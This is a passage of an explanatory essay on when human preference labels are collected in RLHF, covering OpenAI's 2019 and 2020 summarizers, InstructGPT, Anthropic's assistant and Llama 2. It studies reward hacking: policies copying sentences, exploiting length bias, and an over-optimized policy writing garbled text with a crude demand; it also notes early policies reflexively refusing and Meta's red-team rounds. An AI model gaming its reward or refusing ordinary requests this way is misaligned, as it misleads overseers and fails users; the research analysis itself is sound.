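One-off label collection also rewards copying, because steps 1 to 5 above need only labels on the original model's summaries. Continuous collection therefore did not cause the copying. Ziegler and colleagues write that training on feedback consistently increased copying.

OpenAI's table of copying rates leaves out the one-off summarizers. They probably copied less than the continuous ones, because their summaries were often inaccurate and copied sentences rarely are. Their ROUGE score on news articles also suggests they copied less, since it was below the continuous policy's, and lead-3, which only copies, scored higher than both.

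If so, fresh labels made the policy copy more thoroughly, and the labelers' preference for copied sentences may explain part of its 64% and 65% win rates over one-off collection. The gain in accuracy would still be real, but it would come from copying sentences rather than understanding the source better.

Ziegler and colleagues say continuous collection made quality control harder, so they failed to notice the labelers' preference for copying and penalize it. This is plausible only up to a point, because anyone who reads a few summaries next to their sources can see the copying, and the researchers routinely labelled outputs themselves. They also trained three continuous policies on each dataset. They don't say whether they ran these one after another, but if they did, they had chances to spot the problem between runs.

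More time per label wouldn't have been enough either, because several careful labelers following the same instructions could still have chosen the copied summary. On the original model's outputs, they would often have been right to do so. Someone had to decide that copying was a fault and tell the labelers. A break between batches makes that much easier, because researchers can read the new policy's summaries, rewrite the instructions and have old comparisons judged again before training continues. In a continuous run, the reward model is still training on thousands of labels made under the old instructions when the new ones take effect.

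The timing of the labelling partly explains why the copying went uncorrected, and perhaps why it became so complete. The copying began because of the instructions, the labelers' standards and a starting model that couldn't paraphrase accurately. Training the original GPT-2 on batched labels, with the same labelers and instructions, would have tested this directly, but OpenAI changed the timing, model, labelers and instructions together in its next project.

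## Batched collection for summarization in 2020

To get better labels, Stiennon and colleagues switched to collecting comparisons in large batches, as the GPT-2 researchers had proposed, and worked more closely with the labelers. The researchers now agreed with the labelers about as often as with each other. Their policies, with 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters, summarized Reddit posts in at most 48 tokens. Labelers preferred the larger policy's summaries to the human-written ones about 70% of the time.

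The project is good evidence that a language model can learn a lot from a frozen reward model, but much weaker evidence that batches work better than continuous collection, because so much else changed at the same time.

### The cycle as designed

One round of the cycle works like this:

1. The researchers collect summaries of each post from several sources, such as the current policy, the supervised model it started from, and the person who wrote the post.
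2. Labelers compare the summaries in pairs.
3. A new reward model trains on all the labels collected so far. It starts as a copy of the supervised summarizer with a new output layer and makes a single pass over the labels.
4. The researchers freeze the reward model. A new policy starts from the supervised summarizer and writes a million practice summaries, earning the reward model's score minus a KL penalty. For the final policies, β was 0.05.
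5. Summaries from the new policy can go into the next batch.

Separating the stages let the researchers train three to ten versions of each reward model, with different random initializations and data orderings, and keep the one that best predicted a set of held-out labels.

The policy also restarts from the supervised model in every round, so behavior learned from one reward model doesn't carry over to the next. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, later tested this choice in simulation, using a large reward model in place of human labelers. Restarting from the supervised model was reliable, though it discarded the earlier training. Policies that built on the previous round's policy often failed to recover from early overoptimization. Training the reward model on the pooled labels from all rounds, as the 2020 project did, worked much better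 than the alternatives they tried.

One of the sources in step 1, *best-of-N sampling*, needs no policy training. The supervised model writes N summaries of a post, and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. This optimizes the summaries only mildly. For N = 8, the KL divergence from the supervised model's distribution is at most ln 8 − 7/8, or about 1.2 nats. Researchers can therefore show labelers the kind of summary a new reward model scores highly before running any reinforcement learning.

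### What the rounds contained

The actual project was less orderly than the cycle. Stiennon and colleagues list how many labels they collected for each pair of sources, and adding these up gives the size of each round:

| Reward model | Labels so far | New labels | New labels with a summary from a reinforcement-learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| rm1 | 10,790 | 10,790 | 0 |
| rm2 | 41,914 | 31,124 | 0 |
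| rm3 | 47,145 | 5,231 | 2,599 |
| rm4 | 64,709 | 17,564 | 12,081 |

Only 14,680 of the final 64,709 labels, or 22.7%, involve a summary from a policy trained by reinforcement learning. The rest compare supervised models, best-of-N samples and human-written summaries. Labelers had given about two thirds of the labels before they saw any summaries from these policies, and 82% of the labels involving such summaries came in the last round.

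The project collected labels on trained policies' summaries for further training only twice. A policy trained against rm1 supplied samples for the 2,599 labels that went into rm3, and policies trained against rm3 supplied most of the samples for rm4. Summaries from the final policies, trained against rm4, were never labelled for another round of training. The best policy, which had 6.7 billion parameters, therefore learned from a reward model whose training data included reinforcement-learned summaries only from smaller policies.

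This makes the project look more like one-off collection than the diagram of a repeating cycle suggests. But the final policies probably still wrote summaries similar to ones that had been labelled. They started from supervised models, and labelers had seen thousands of summaries by models of that kind. The last round also included summaries from several 1.3-billion-parameter policies that had already trained against a similar reward model. If training changed the final 1.3-billion-parameter policy in the same way, its summaries would have resembled some of those in rm4's training data.

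The researchers had no systematic plan for which policies to sample. They chose whatever seemed best at the time, and they thought a simpler, more orderly approach could probably replicate their results. Later reward models also had better training settings and cleaner data. Any improvement from rm1 to rm4 therefore reflects more labels and better engineering as well as fresher labels.

Human-written summaries made up another large part of the data. Half of the labels used to train rm2 compare a model's summary with the one the post's author wrote. In 2019, the labels for reward training covered only texts by the starting model and the current policy. Training on human writing gives the reward model examples of good summaries that the policy can't yet produce. In a batched system, this could partly make up for stale labels, since the policy is supposed to improve toward such summaries.

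### What slower labels allowed

The researchers did many comparisons themselves and discussed their disagreements with a few labelers before writing the instructions. They hired about 80 contractors through the freelancing site Upwork and two labelling companies, Scale and Lionbridge. New labelers went through paid training on a shared set of comparisons. For some of these, they saw right away which summary the researchers had chosen and why. Those who were fast enough and agreed often enough with the researchers could stay.

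The instructions listed several qualities for labelers to weigh, with the most important first. A good summary should convey the essence of the post to someone who can't read it. To put labelers in that reader's position, the website showed them the summaries first and asked them to write down what they thought had happened. After writing this "naive interpretation", they read the post and compared the two summaries on a nine-point scale, which recorded both their choice and their confidence in it.

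One record in the code release by Stiennon and colleagues shows why this helps. A Reddit user described a collision in which a speeding driver pushed their car two or three metres across the road, and asked how to get the driver's speed investigated. A policy trained against rm3 summarized this as "2-3m damage" to the car and a general request for information. The labeler, who had seen only the summary, noted a question about whether speeding had caused the accident. In their own summary, the Reddit user said they suspected speeding but couldn't prove it without an investigation. The labeler preferred this summary, with a confidence of 8. A labeler who had read the post first might have filled in what the policy's summary left out.

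Stiennon and colleagues report that the training labels took thousands of hours. Even at 2,000 hours, each summary comparison would have taken nearly two minutes on average, compared with three to five seconds for the Atari clips. Labelers were also paid by the hour, so they couldn't earn more by rushing.

After each batch, the researchers could compare labelers because 10% to 20% of each person's questions were also answered by others. The researchers used these shared questions as a rough measure of quality and showed labelers where they had disagreed with each other. They also answered some questions themselves to see how well each labeler's answers matched theirs. Labelers could ask about difficult cases in a shared chat room, and some had video calls with the researchers. The researchers kept good labelers for the whole project and let the weakest go.

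Labelers' standards could still shift over the months. To detect this, the researchers included in most batches comparisons between the supervised model's summaries and the human-written ones. Neither the model nor the human-written summaries changed over time, so if labelers started to prefer one more often, the cause had to be the labelers or chance. The researchers found that the preference stayed roughly constant. However, if each batch had 1,000 such comparisons, for example, a shift of three or four percentage points between two batches could easily be noise. The check would also miss labelers becoming more tolerant of a fault that only the reinforcement-learned policies had.

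Batching was expected to let several people judge each comparison, but Stiennon and colleagues usually collected a single label because they wanted more comparisons. They spent the extra time batching allowed on training labelers and understanding disagreements instead. Where they had enough overlapping answers, taking the most common choice of three labelers raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%.

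Paid training, longer instructions and hourly pay would also have been possible in a continuous system, because they only require preparation. It would have been harder to discuss disagreements before the labels affected a policy.

### Agreement between labelers and researchers

The new process seems to have fixed the mismatch in the 2019 project. Labelers agreed with researchers on 77% ± 2% of comparisons, and researchers agreed with each other on 73% ± 4%. The difference could be chance. A real difference wouldn't be very surprising either, because the project had selected labelers for agreeing with the researchers.

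These rates aren't directly comparable with those from 2019, when people chose among four summaries instead of two. A rough correction is to ask how much of the possible agreement above chance people achieved:

corrected agreement = (agreement − chance) / (1 − chance)

Chance is 25% with four options and 50% with two.

| Pair | 2019, Reddit summaries | Corrected | 2020, Reddit summaries | Corrected |
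|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labeler and researcher | 38% | 17% | 77% | 54% |
| Two researchers | 61% | 48% | 73% | 46% |

Researchers agreed with each other about equally well in both years, so the task doesn't seem to have become much less subjective. The labelers went from far below the researchers' level to about matching it. The correction is crude, and the 2020 figures leave out comparisons where someone had no preference, but a difference this large probably reflects a real improvement in how well labelers understood what the researchers wanted.

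The 77% figure comes from pairs of summaries by the 1.3-billion-parameter supervised model, for which the researchers had the most labels of their own. They estimated agreement across the whole training set at 73%, plus or minus 3 points. Agreement ranged from about 65% for the weakest labelers on the hardest comparisons to about 85% for the strongest labelers on the easiest.

The hardest comparisons were between two varied samples from the same policy trained with reinforcement learning. Even researchers agreed with each other on only about 65% of these, compared with about 80% when one summary came from a supervised model and the other from a person. After discussing a comparison, they agreed about 95% of the time.

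Fresh labels, collected on the current policy's summaries, cover the kind of text the reward model has to score, but each one is less reliable than an older label. If agreement is treated as the chance that a label is correct, one label at 80% agreement carries about as much information as four at 65%. This is only a rough guide, because an easy comparison may add little to what the reward model has already learned. Still, it suggests that the older labels in a mixed dataset are more useful than their age implies.

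Filtering out less reliable labels didn't help. Low-confidence labels were less useful than the others, but a reward model did better with them than without them. Leaving out the labelers who agreed least with the researchers didn't improve accuracy either. Once labelers roughly understand the task, their remaining mistakes may be mostly random, unlike the 2019 labelers' shared preference for copied sentences.

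### How good the summaries were

Labelers preferred the smaller policy's summaries to the human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model about ten times its size. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, these rates imply that labelers would prefer the smaller model's summary in about two out of three direct comparisons, assuming their preferences are consistent across opponents. The smaller model clearly learned something from feedback that the larger one had not learned by imitating Reddit users.

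Part of that gain came from length. The 24-to-48-token range left room for summaries to grow, labelers tended to prefer longer ones, and the policies learned to write close to the maximum. To correct for this, Stiennon and colleagues fitted a statistical model that predicted each choice from which policies wrote the summaries and the logarithm of the ratio of their lengths. They then set this logarithm to zero, as if both summaries had the same length. OpenAI's post about the project, *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, reports that the correction lowered the larger policy's win rate against human-written summaries from 70% to 65%, so length explains about a quarter of its lead over 50%.

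Labelers also rated individual summaries from 1 to 7. The larger policy got a perfect overall score 45% of the time, compared with 23% for the human-written summaries and 20% for a supervised model of the same size. It improved on the supervised models in accuracy, coherence and coverage (how much of the important information a summary includes). The improvement was largest in coverage, though longer summaries can naturally cover more. Some of the policy's summaries were still inaccurate.

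The policies also did well on news articles, even though all their human feedback had come from Reddit. The larger policy scored almost as well as a supervised model of the same size trained on news summaries, although its summaries were about half as long as those of news-trained models. When the researchers controlled for length, it scored above the human-written summaries, but these were a poor standard, since copying the start of an article could beat them. The Reddit-trained policy also outperformed its supervised equivalent on articles that neither had trained to summarize, which is better evidence that it had learned something about summaries in general.

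The project was expensive, requiring both labelers' time and about 320 GPU-days of reinforcement learning for the larger policy, equivalent to running 32 graphics processors for ten days. The researchers couldn't afford to also collect an equally large set of high-quality human-written summaries and train a supervised model on them. Their supervised baselines learned from ordinary Reddit summaries, so the advantage of the models trained with feedback may have come partly from the extra effort spent on their data, rather than from the use of feedback itself.

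As in 2019, the same pool of people supplied the training labels and judged the results, which favours the trained policies. But this time researchers agreed with labelers on 73% of the final comparisons, as often as labelers agreed with each other. A group with different ideas about what makes a good summary might still have given different win rates.

### Optimizing rm3 too far

The researchers tested how far a policy can safely train against a frozen reward model by training a series of policies against rm3, using weaker KL penalties to allow more optimization. Labelers then compared each policy's summaries with the human-written ones.

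A little optimization made labelers like the summaries more, roughly as the reward model, rm3, predicted. With more optimization, rm3 predicted further improvement, but the labelers' preference levelled off and then fell. At the highest levels of optimization, higher rm3 scores went with summaries that people liked less.

The reward model's scores gave some warning. According to OpenAI, the policies that people liked best produced summaries with about the same predicted reward as the top 1% of human-written ones. Almost no human-written summaries scored above that level, and the reward model was rating texts there that were unlike those it had learned from.

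The summaries show what rm3 had come to reward. In one post, a 28-year-old man asks whether he is too old to start gymnastics. The supervised model summarized this in a plain sentence. The heavily optimized policy's summary began: "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons despite obvious interest???" It then made up setbacks and ended with a crude demand to change an unspecified policy. Summaries of unrelated posts ended with the same demand.

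The style may exaggerate qualities that people wanted. Dense, telegraphic phrases fit more of the post into 48 tokens, and labelers valued coverage. That doesn't explain the crude demand. If no labeled summary contained it, no comparison could have trained rm3 to reflect how much people hate it, and finding one such phrase was enough for the policy to use it everywhere.

Only about 5.5% of rm3's labels involved a policy trained with reinforcement learning. A reward model with a larger share of such labels should withstand more optimization, and rm4's share was four times as large. But the researchers published this experiment only for rm3, so the size of the improvement is unknown. In the simulations by Wolf and colleagues, reward models became harder to exploit with each round, but some overoptimization remained after four rounds under every arrangement. Under most arrangements, the gains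 in quality were small after three rounds. Wolf and colleagues used much smaller models than the 2020 project and a very weak KL penalty, which makes exploitation easier. Human labelers would also make mistakes that the simulated judge did not.

Overoptimization also happens without human feedback. Choosing summaries by their ROUGE scores improved them at first and then made them worse. Their quality peaked sooner than with any of the learned reward models, and at a much lower level.

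### Where the reward model was accurate

On summaries similar to those it was trained on, the reward model was good at detecting small differences in quality. Stiennon and colleagues asked people to improve summaries with small edits, then checked whether the reward model preferred the edited versions. The larger final model did so 82.8% of the time, close to the 84.1% for a separate group of people. When the researchers swapped the roles of people in a summary, making it inaccurate, the model preferred the original 97.2% of the time. A model that only detected copied phrases or fluent sentences would have had trouble with this second test, because both versions use nearly the same words.

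The reward model was clearly biased toward longer summaries. When an edit improved a summary by making it shorter, people preferred the edited version 76.4% of the time, while the reward model preferred it only 62.6% of the time. The policy could exploit this difference by writing longer summaries, up to the length limit. Fresh labels might have corrected the extra preference for length that the reward model had added, but they would not necessarily have solved the problem, because labelers also preferred longer summaries.

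Its accuracy also fell on summaries by the final policies, where it agreed with labelers on about 62% of comparisons. People found these pairs difficult too, so some of the decline is due to the summaries being more similar. Some may also be due to distribution shift, but it's impossible to tell from the agreement rate alone how much each contributed.

### What changed between the two projects

The 2019 and 2020 win rates against human-written Reddit summaries can't be compared directly, because neither team had the same people compare both systems on the same posts. The 2019 copying policy won 96% of the time, while the 2020 policies won 61% and 70% of the time despite being much better.

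Nearly every part of the system had changed:

| Part of the system | 2019 main summarizers | 2020 summarizers |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Continuous | Batched |
| Labelers | Freelancers whom Scale AI checked with benchmarks | About 80 contractors with paid training and feedback from researchers |
| Instructions | A few lines | Detailed guidance, examples and naive interpretations |
| Question | Best of four | Better of two, with a confidence rating |
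| Texts compared | The starting model and current policy | Several policies, best-of-N samples and human-written summaries |
| Policy size | 774 million parameters | 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion |
| Starting point | GPT-2 without training on summaries | A supervised summarizer |
| Reddit data | The broader TL;DR dataset | 123,169 filtered posts with summaries of 24 to 48 tokens |
| Value network | Shared with the policy | Separate |

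Partway through a summary, the *value network* estimates the final reward. The training algorithm compares the actual reward with this estimate to determine which word choices to encourage. In 2019, the value estimate and the policy shared one network, so learning to predict rewards could damage the network's ability to write. Stiennon and colleagues gave the value network its own parameters and started it as a copy of the reward model. In a direct comparison, this produced clearly higher rewards. Higher reward doesn't always mean better summaries, but the comparison shows that at least one improvement did not depend on when people supplied their labels.

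Model size also mattered, with the larger policy winning 9 percentage points more often than the smaller one against the same kind of human-written summaries. In separate tests, doubling the size of the reward model raised its accuracy by about 1.8 percentage points, while doubling the number of labels raised it by about 1.1. The increase from 774 million to 6.7 billion parameters is a little over three doublings, which would add about 5.6 points if the trend held at those sizes. The number of labels rose only slightly, from 60,000 in the largest 2019 runs to 64,709, though each of the earlier labels covered four texts.

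In 2019, starting from a supervised model had already sharply reduced copying under continuous collection. Nobody tested the filter on its own, but removing very short summaries and unsuitable forums must have improved both the examples for supervised training and the summaries used for comparison in the evaluation. Both projects used a KL penalty, so its presence alone can't explain the difference between them, although its strength relative to the reward changed.

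The remaining factors, the timing and the labelers, are hard to separate even in principle. Batching gave the researchers time to train people, study disagreements and clarify the instructions. If that work produced the better labels, batching was indirectly part of the reason. But an equally careful team with well-trained labelers on call might have achieved the same with continuous collection, while also giving the policy fresher labels. The 2020 results include no comparison with continuous collection under those conditions.

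The first NeurIPS reviewer of *Learning to summarize with human feedback* (2020) understood the paper to claim that offline feedback is better than online feedback, and asked whether the researchers had tested this. The fourth reviewer asked for the 2019 system as a baseline and was unconvinced by the vague descriptions of what had improved. This reviewer also did not accept the close relationship with labelers as a contribution, which seems too harsh given how far apart the labelers and researchers had been a year earlier.

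The second reviewer found nothing new in the technique but thought the larger models and additional data had led to substantially different conclusions from the earlier work's. In its summary of the reviews, NeurIPS also credited the scale of the data and models. Neither singled out batching as the reason for the results. Three of the four reviewers praised the results or the released data from the start, and the fourth raised their score from 2 to 6 after the researchers responded.

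For a 2024 reproduction, Hugging Face used OpenAI's released labels to train policies from another family of language models, Pythia. Nobody labelled the Pythia models' own summaries, so this was one-off collection by the definitions used here, with the added handicap that other models had written the labelled texts. Larger models still gave better results, as in 2020. The versions with 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters beat OpenAI's released 1.3-billion-parameter policy when GPT-3.5 judged the summaries.

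The reproduction shows that a summarizer can do well without new labels on its own outputs. OpenAI's later rounds may still have been necessary, because the reproduction used labels collected in them. Hugging Face's reward models also trained on 92,858 comparisons, more than rm4 had, and the winning policies were at least twice the size of the one they beat.

A cheaper experiment could isolate the effect of the later rounds more directly. Each released comparison records which policies wrote the two summaries. Researchers could train one reward model on the 50,029 comparisons that include no summary from a policy trained with reinforcement learning, and another on an equally large sample from the full set. They could then train several policies against each reward model and have people compare the results. If the labelers, instructions and model sizes were held constant, a difference would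 show how much it helped to have labelers judge the trained policies' summaries.

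## Batched collection for general assistants

A general assistant has to answer questions, write stories, explain code and turn down dangerous requests, often over several turns of conversation. In 2022 and 2023, three companies published detailed accounts of training such assistants on human comparisons, which all three collected in batches. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI turned GPT-3 into a family of models called InstructGPT. Bai and colleagues trained an assistant at Anthropic, and *Llama 2* (2023) describes a chat model that Meta released to the public.

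Those models are long obsolete. The companies also differed a lot in how often they refreshed their labels:

| | InstructGPT | Anthropic's assistant | Llama 2-Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelers | About 40 screened contractors | Crowdworkers, about 20 of whom supplied most of the data | Annotators from outside companies |
| Task | Rank four to nine responses | Pick one of two responses at each turn | Write a prompt, then pick one of two responses |
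| Amount | Rankings for 33,207 prompts | About 162,000 comparisons | 1,418,091 comparisons |
| Labels on reinforcement-learned policies | "Some" | About 22,000 | No separate count |
| Rhythm | No published schedule | Roughly weekly retraining for the last five weeks | 14 weekly batches, five successive policies |

### InstructGPT's labels came mostly from supervised models

Ouyang and colleagues hired their contractors through Upwork and Scale AI. A screening test measured, among other things, how often candidates' rankings matched the researchers'. Much as in the 2020 summarization project, labelers received training, detailed instructions and a shared chat room for questions. They agreed with each other about 73% of the time. To save money, the researchers usually assigned only one labeler to each comparison.

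A full ranking gives more information than the GPT-2 project's choice of the best of four. Ranking K responses gives K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so four responses give 6 pairs and nine give 36. The 33,207 prompts therefore give between about 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs, minus any ties.

The pairs from one prompt overlap heavily because each response appears in up to eight of them. When the researchers shuffled all the pairs together, the reward model was trained on the same responses repeatedly and overfitted within a single pass through the data. They solved this by putting every pair from a prompt into the same training step.

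Ouyang and colleagues write that labelling and policy training can repeat indefinitely, with new comparisons collected on the current best policy each time. In practice, most of their comparisons came from supervised models and only some from policies trained with reinforcement learning. They give no percentages, but the share may have been similar to that in the 2020 project, where 22.7% of the labels involved a reinforcement-learned policy. Either way, InstructGPT was also closer to one-off collection than to a repeating cycle.

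The researchers trained policies of 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters against a single 6-billion-parameter reward model. Each policy wrote 256,000 responses during training, about eight for each of 31,000 prompts, whereas the 2020 summarizers wrote a million summaries. A shorter run gives a policy less time to drift from the labelled samples. The paper relies on a KL penalty to limit overoptimization and includes no experiment on how the age of the labels affects results.

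Labelers still preferred InstructGPT's responses to those of the 175-billion-parameter supervised model about 73% of the time. This comparison is a better test of the feedback than the more famous one with the original GPT-3, which had never trained on labelers' example answers. The result supports the lesson of the 2020 project, that a policy can improve a great deal from labels mostly on the outputs of its supervised predecessors. OpenAI didn't publish a version trained on fresher labels, so the paper can't show how much more they would have helped.

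InstructGPT did depend on a different kind of cycle, because a developer needs a reasonably good assistant before people will show what they want from one. Customers rarely sent plain instructions to the original GPT-3, so labelers had to write the first prompts themselves. OpenAI trained a supervised model on the labelers' example answers and released it for testing in early 2021. People who tried early models of this kind on OpenAI's website then supplied about 80% of the prompts for the reward model.

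The final models also had a fault similar to the copying seen in 2019. When asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that nobody could accurately predict the result and listed the factors involved. Labelers had been instructed to reward admissions of uncertainty, and Ouyang and colleagues suspect that the reward model learned to favour hedging in general. If so, collecting more labels under the same instructions would probably have made the hedging worse.

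### Anthropic's weekly rounds

Bai and colleagues read samples of workers' conversations and kept those who wrote well and raised varied subjects, rather than selecting people who agreed with the researchers. They guessed that these workers would also judge responses better. When the researchers checked later, they agreed with the workers' choices only about 63% of the time, compared with 77% in the 2020 project.

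A worker chatted with the model about any text-based task and saw two responses at each turn. The one the worker chose became part of the conversation, which produced about four comparisons on average. In a separate task, workers tried to provoke the model and chose the more harmful response. The comparisons came in three stages:

| Responses came from | Helpfulness comparisons | Harmfulness comparisons |
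|---|---|---|
| The starting model, with 52 billion parameters | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| Best-of-N sampling from the starting model, usually with N = 16 | 52,000 | 2,000 |
| Reinforcement-learned policies | 22,000 | None |

The third stage lasted about five weeks, so it produced roughly 4,400 comparisons a week. Each round had four steps:

1. The researchers train the best policy they can and put it on the chat website.
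2. Workers compare its responses.
3. The researchers add the new comparisons to all the old ones and train new reward models on the mixture.
4. They train new policies against these reward models, and the cycle repeats.

Feedback was collected in rounds because the starting model seldom wrote an excellent answer, and even less often wrote two to the same prompt. The first reward models were therefore trained on many comparisons between poor and decent answers but few between good and very good ones, which a reward model has to tell apart as the policy improves.

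Bai and colleagues showed the effect without collecting new labels. They split the comparisons from the first two stages in half and trained a separate reward model on each half. They then trained a policy against the first model and scored its responses with both. The scores agreed closely for about 150,000 training samples. After that, the first model gave higher scores than the second, a sign that the policy had begun to exploit errors specific to the first. The test probably understates the problem, because both halves came from the same workers and the same kinds of responses, so the two models would share many errors.

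Comparisons between better responses were harder to predict. The final reward model, trained on data from all three stages, picked the workers' choice 74% of the time on new comparisons from the first stage, 70% on those from the second and 67% on those from the third.

Anthropic also relied on fresh labels more than OpenAI did, because its KL penalty was so small. β was 0.001 and the divergence usually stayed below 100 nats, so the penalty reduced the reward by less than 0.1 points on average. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a 0.1-point gap corresponds to a 52.5% preference, which is close to an even split. Bai and colleagues thought the penalty might be completely unnecessary.

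Reinforcement learning makes a policy's responses less varied, so comparisons from a single late policy might add little to the reward model's training. The researchers partly addressed this by putting several policies from different rounds and points in training on the website at once. This also let them see which policies the workers preferred.

### Whether the fresh labels caused the improvement

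Bai and colleagues twice compared a policy trained with the third-stage labels to one trained on "static" data, but only the second comparison held the amount of data fixed.

In the first, workers clearly preferred the policies trained on all three stages to those trained on the first two. But the newer policies also used about 20% more comparisons and better training settings. Their training algorithm went over each sample four times instead of once, and their reward model could process twice as much text. Any of these changes could have contributed to the workers' preference.

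In a controlled version, the researchers used identical settings to train one policy on the 44,000 helpfulness comparisons from the starting model and another on an equally large mixture with about 15,000 comparisons from each stage. Workers again clearly preferred the policy trained on the mixture, so the advantage didn't come merely from having more labels.

That is good evidence for collecting labels on improved responses, but weaker evidence for retraining every week. Only a third of the mixture came from reinforcement-learned policies. Another third came from best-of-N sampling, which needs just one reward model and no policy training. A mixture of the first two stages alone might have done nearly as well, but the controlled experiment didn't include one.

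Two other things differed between the runs. The workers changed during the project, and Bai and colleagues think their quality probably improved, so the later labels may have been better as well as fresher. Each policy also trained on different prompts, which came from its own set of comparisons along with some that a language model had written. A cleaner experiment would have had the same workers label the starting model's responses again during the last five weeks. I would still expect the mixture to do better, but perhaps by a smaller margin.

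Conversation introduced a form of distribution shift that did not arise in summarization, because an assistant's earlier answers become part of its next prompt. During training, Anthropic's policy wrote only the last response in conversations that other models had started, whereas the models that workers tested wrote every response.

The reward model's scores on the training-style prompts greatly overestimated how much workers would prefer the later policies. When Bai and colleagues applied the same reward model to the workers' own conversations, its predictions came much closer to the workers' preferences. Much of the apparent exploitation of the reward model was therefore due to a mismatch between the training-style prompts and the workers' conversations. Labels from live conversations with the current policy at least cover the kind of conversation workers have with it.

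### Llama 2's growing batches

Meta's annotators wrote a prompt and chose between responses from two versions of the model. They also recorded whether their choice was significantly better, better, slightly better or about the same. The weekly batches grew from 5,561 comparisons in the first to 249,356 in the fourteenth, as Meta brought in more annotators and they became faster.

The last seven batches contain 80% of the labels, whereas the Atari and GPT-2 schedules collected most of their labels early. Meta's pattern seems to have come more from hiring than from any theory about when to collect labels, but it weighted the reward model's data toward the later, better policies.

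Of the three papers, *Llama 2* is the most explicit about stale labels. As the chat model improved, its responses changed, and the paper warns that a reward model's accuracy "can quickly degrade" without examples of the new responses. Meta therefore collected comparisons using its latest models before each new round of policy training. The paper cites earlier research for this risk but gives no figure for how fast accuracy fell.

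Unlike the Atari researchers, Meta kept its old labels. It trained its final helpfulness reward model on all its helpfulness comparisons, from every batch, together with some safety comparisons and public data. Meta had started with public datasets, including Anthropic's and OpenAI's, because it had few comparisons of its own. It kept those datasets because they did no visible harm and might make the reward model harder to exploit.

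Meta trained five successive policies, called RLHF-V1 to RLHF-V5, about one for every three batches. For the first four, Meta used best-of-N sampling from the latest model and then trained a model to imitate the winning responses. Meta added the standard reinforcement learning algorithm only for the fifth.

Under this procedure, RLHF-V3 learned only from responses that RLHF-V2 had written, and it got worse at writing rhyming poems even as it improved overall. If one version rarely rhymes, the next has few good rhymes to imitate. Meta fixed the problem by bringing back the best responses from all earlier versions, so old responses, like old labels, remained useful even though the system was designed to stay current. Meta published no figures for the improvement.

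Meta included both the old and the new model in each round of labelling, so the annotators' usual comparisons also showed whether the new one was better, without extra labelling. The researchers also scored the policies with a separate reward model trained on public data. If scores had kept rising on the main reward model but not on the separate one, that would have suggested that the policy was exploiting the main one. They saw no such divergence and suggested that the regular updates may have prevented it. That explanation is reasonable, but they had no policy trained without the updates for comparison.

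As the models improved, annotators in later batches rated the two responses about equally good much more often. These pairs were also harder for the reward model. On the helpfulness test set, it picked the annotator's choice 81% of the time when that choice was significantly better, but only 55% of the time when the difference was negligible.

Meta used the strength of each preference by adding a margin m to the usual loss:

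loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected) − m)

Here σ is the function that turns a score gap into a probability. In the milder version Meta tested, m was 1 for a significantly better response and 0 for a negligible difference. If the chosen response scores one point higher, the loss is 0.31 with m at 0 but 0.69 with m at 1, so training widens the score gap more when one response is clearly better. Average accuracy rose only from 62.5% to 63.0%. The extra detail from annotators evidently couldn't make up for how similar the responses had become.

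The versions improved steadily and overtook ChatGPT after the third, as scored by Meta's own reward models. Human judges were less favourable, preferring the largest final model 36% of the time and ChatGPT 32.5% of the time, and calling a tie in the other 31.5%. The steady improvement also doesn't show how much fresh labels helped, because each version was trained with more labels in total, and the prompts, annotators and training methods changed along the way.

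### Why assistants suited rounds

None of the three projects tested batches against continuous collection. The nature of the work led them to collect in rounds, partly because judging responses takes so long. In the last Llama 2 batch, responses averaged 259 tokens, so a pair came to roughly 390 words. At 240 words a minute, an annotator needs about 1.6 minutes to read both, far longer than a whole Atari comparison took. Reading the whole batch would take about 6,700 hours, or a full working week for nearly 170 people, not counting time spent writing the prompts or choosing between the responses.

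Training the policy was quick compared with collecting annotations. Each step of reinforcement learning on the largest Llama 2 model took about 330 seconds, so a run of 200 to 400 steps took between 18 and 37 hours. If training had run alongside annotation, it would have been idle for most of the week.

Conversations are also awkward to fit into a continuous loop. A worker needs a model that replies within seconds, and hundreds of workers may be talking to it at once. If the developer replaces the model halfway through a conversation, the new model has to continue from what the old one wrote. Serving the same few models for a week is much simpler.

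The prompts were more varied than in any earlier project. About 46% of InstructGPT's prompts asked for original writing, 12% were open questions and 11% asked for ideas, with the rest spread over chat, rewriting, summarization and other tasks. A developer can check a finished batch for missing tasks and ask for them in the next one. Meta planned for such changes by having its annotators start with fairly simple prompts and move on to harder ones and new skills as the model improved.

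Ouyang and colleagues also changed what they asked of labelers during the project. They rewrote their instructions as they found points that confused people. Their labelers prioritized helpfulness when producing training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluations. The reward model therefore learned a somewhat different standard from the one used in those evaluations.

Anthropic's harmfulness labels are a more serious example. Workers chose the *more* harmful response at each turn to explore how badly the model might behave. The conversations got worse as they went on, and beyond the first turn the reward model was never trained on a thoughtful reply to a harmful request. It did learn that refusing was safe, and some early policies told users to seek therapy whenever they expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues reduced the problem by training on a larger share of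 helpfulness prompts, and they planned to have workers choose the best response in future. New labels collected under the old instructions would have had the same gap.

Finally, a company that releases an assistant has to test it, and the results are hard to interpret if the model changes during the test. Meta had more than 350 people try to provoke unsafe responses, and repeated the tests over several months as new versions came out. For the smallest model, the number of successful prompts per person per hour fell from 1.8 to 0.45. On average, 90% of the prompts that had worked in earlier tests failed on each new candidate. Meta then used conversations from the tests in later training, so testing, like labelling, took place in rounds between model updates.

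### Buying comparisons in 2026

Weekly batches remained in use after these systems, partly for commercial reasons. Lambert describes a typical small contract, worth about $500,000, in which a data company delivers comparisons to a developer every week for six weeks. The two spend the first weeks settling the instructions, and the developer expects to throw away more of the early data. By the fourth or fifth week, the labels should be visibly improving the model.

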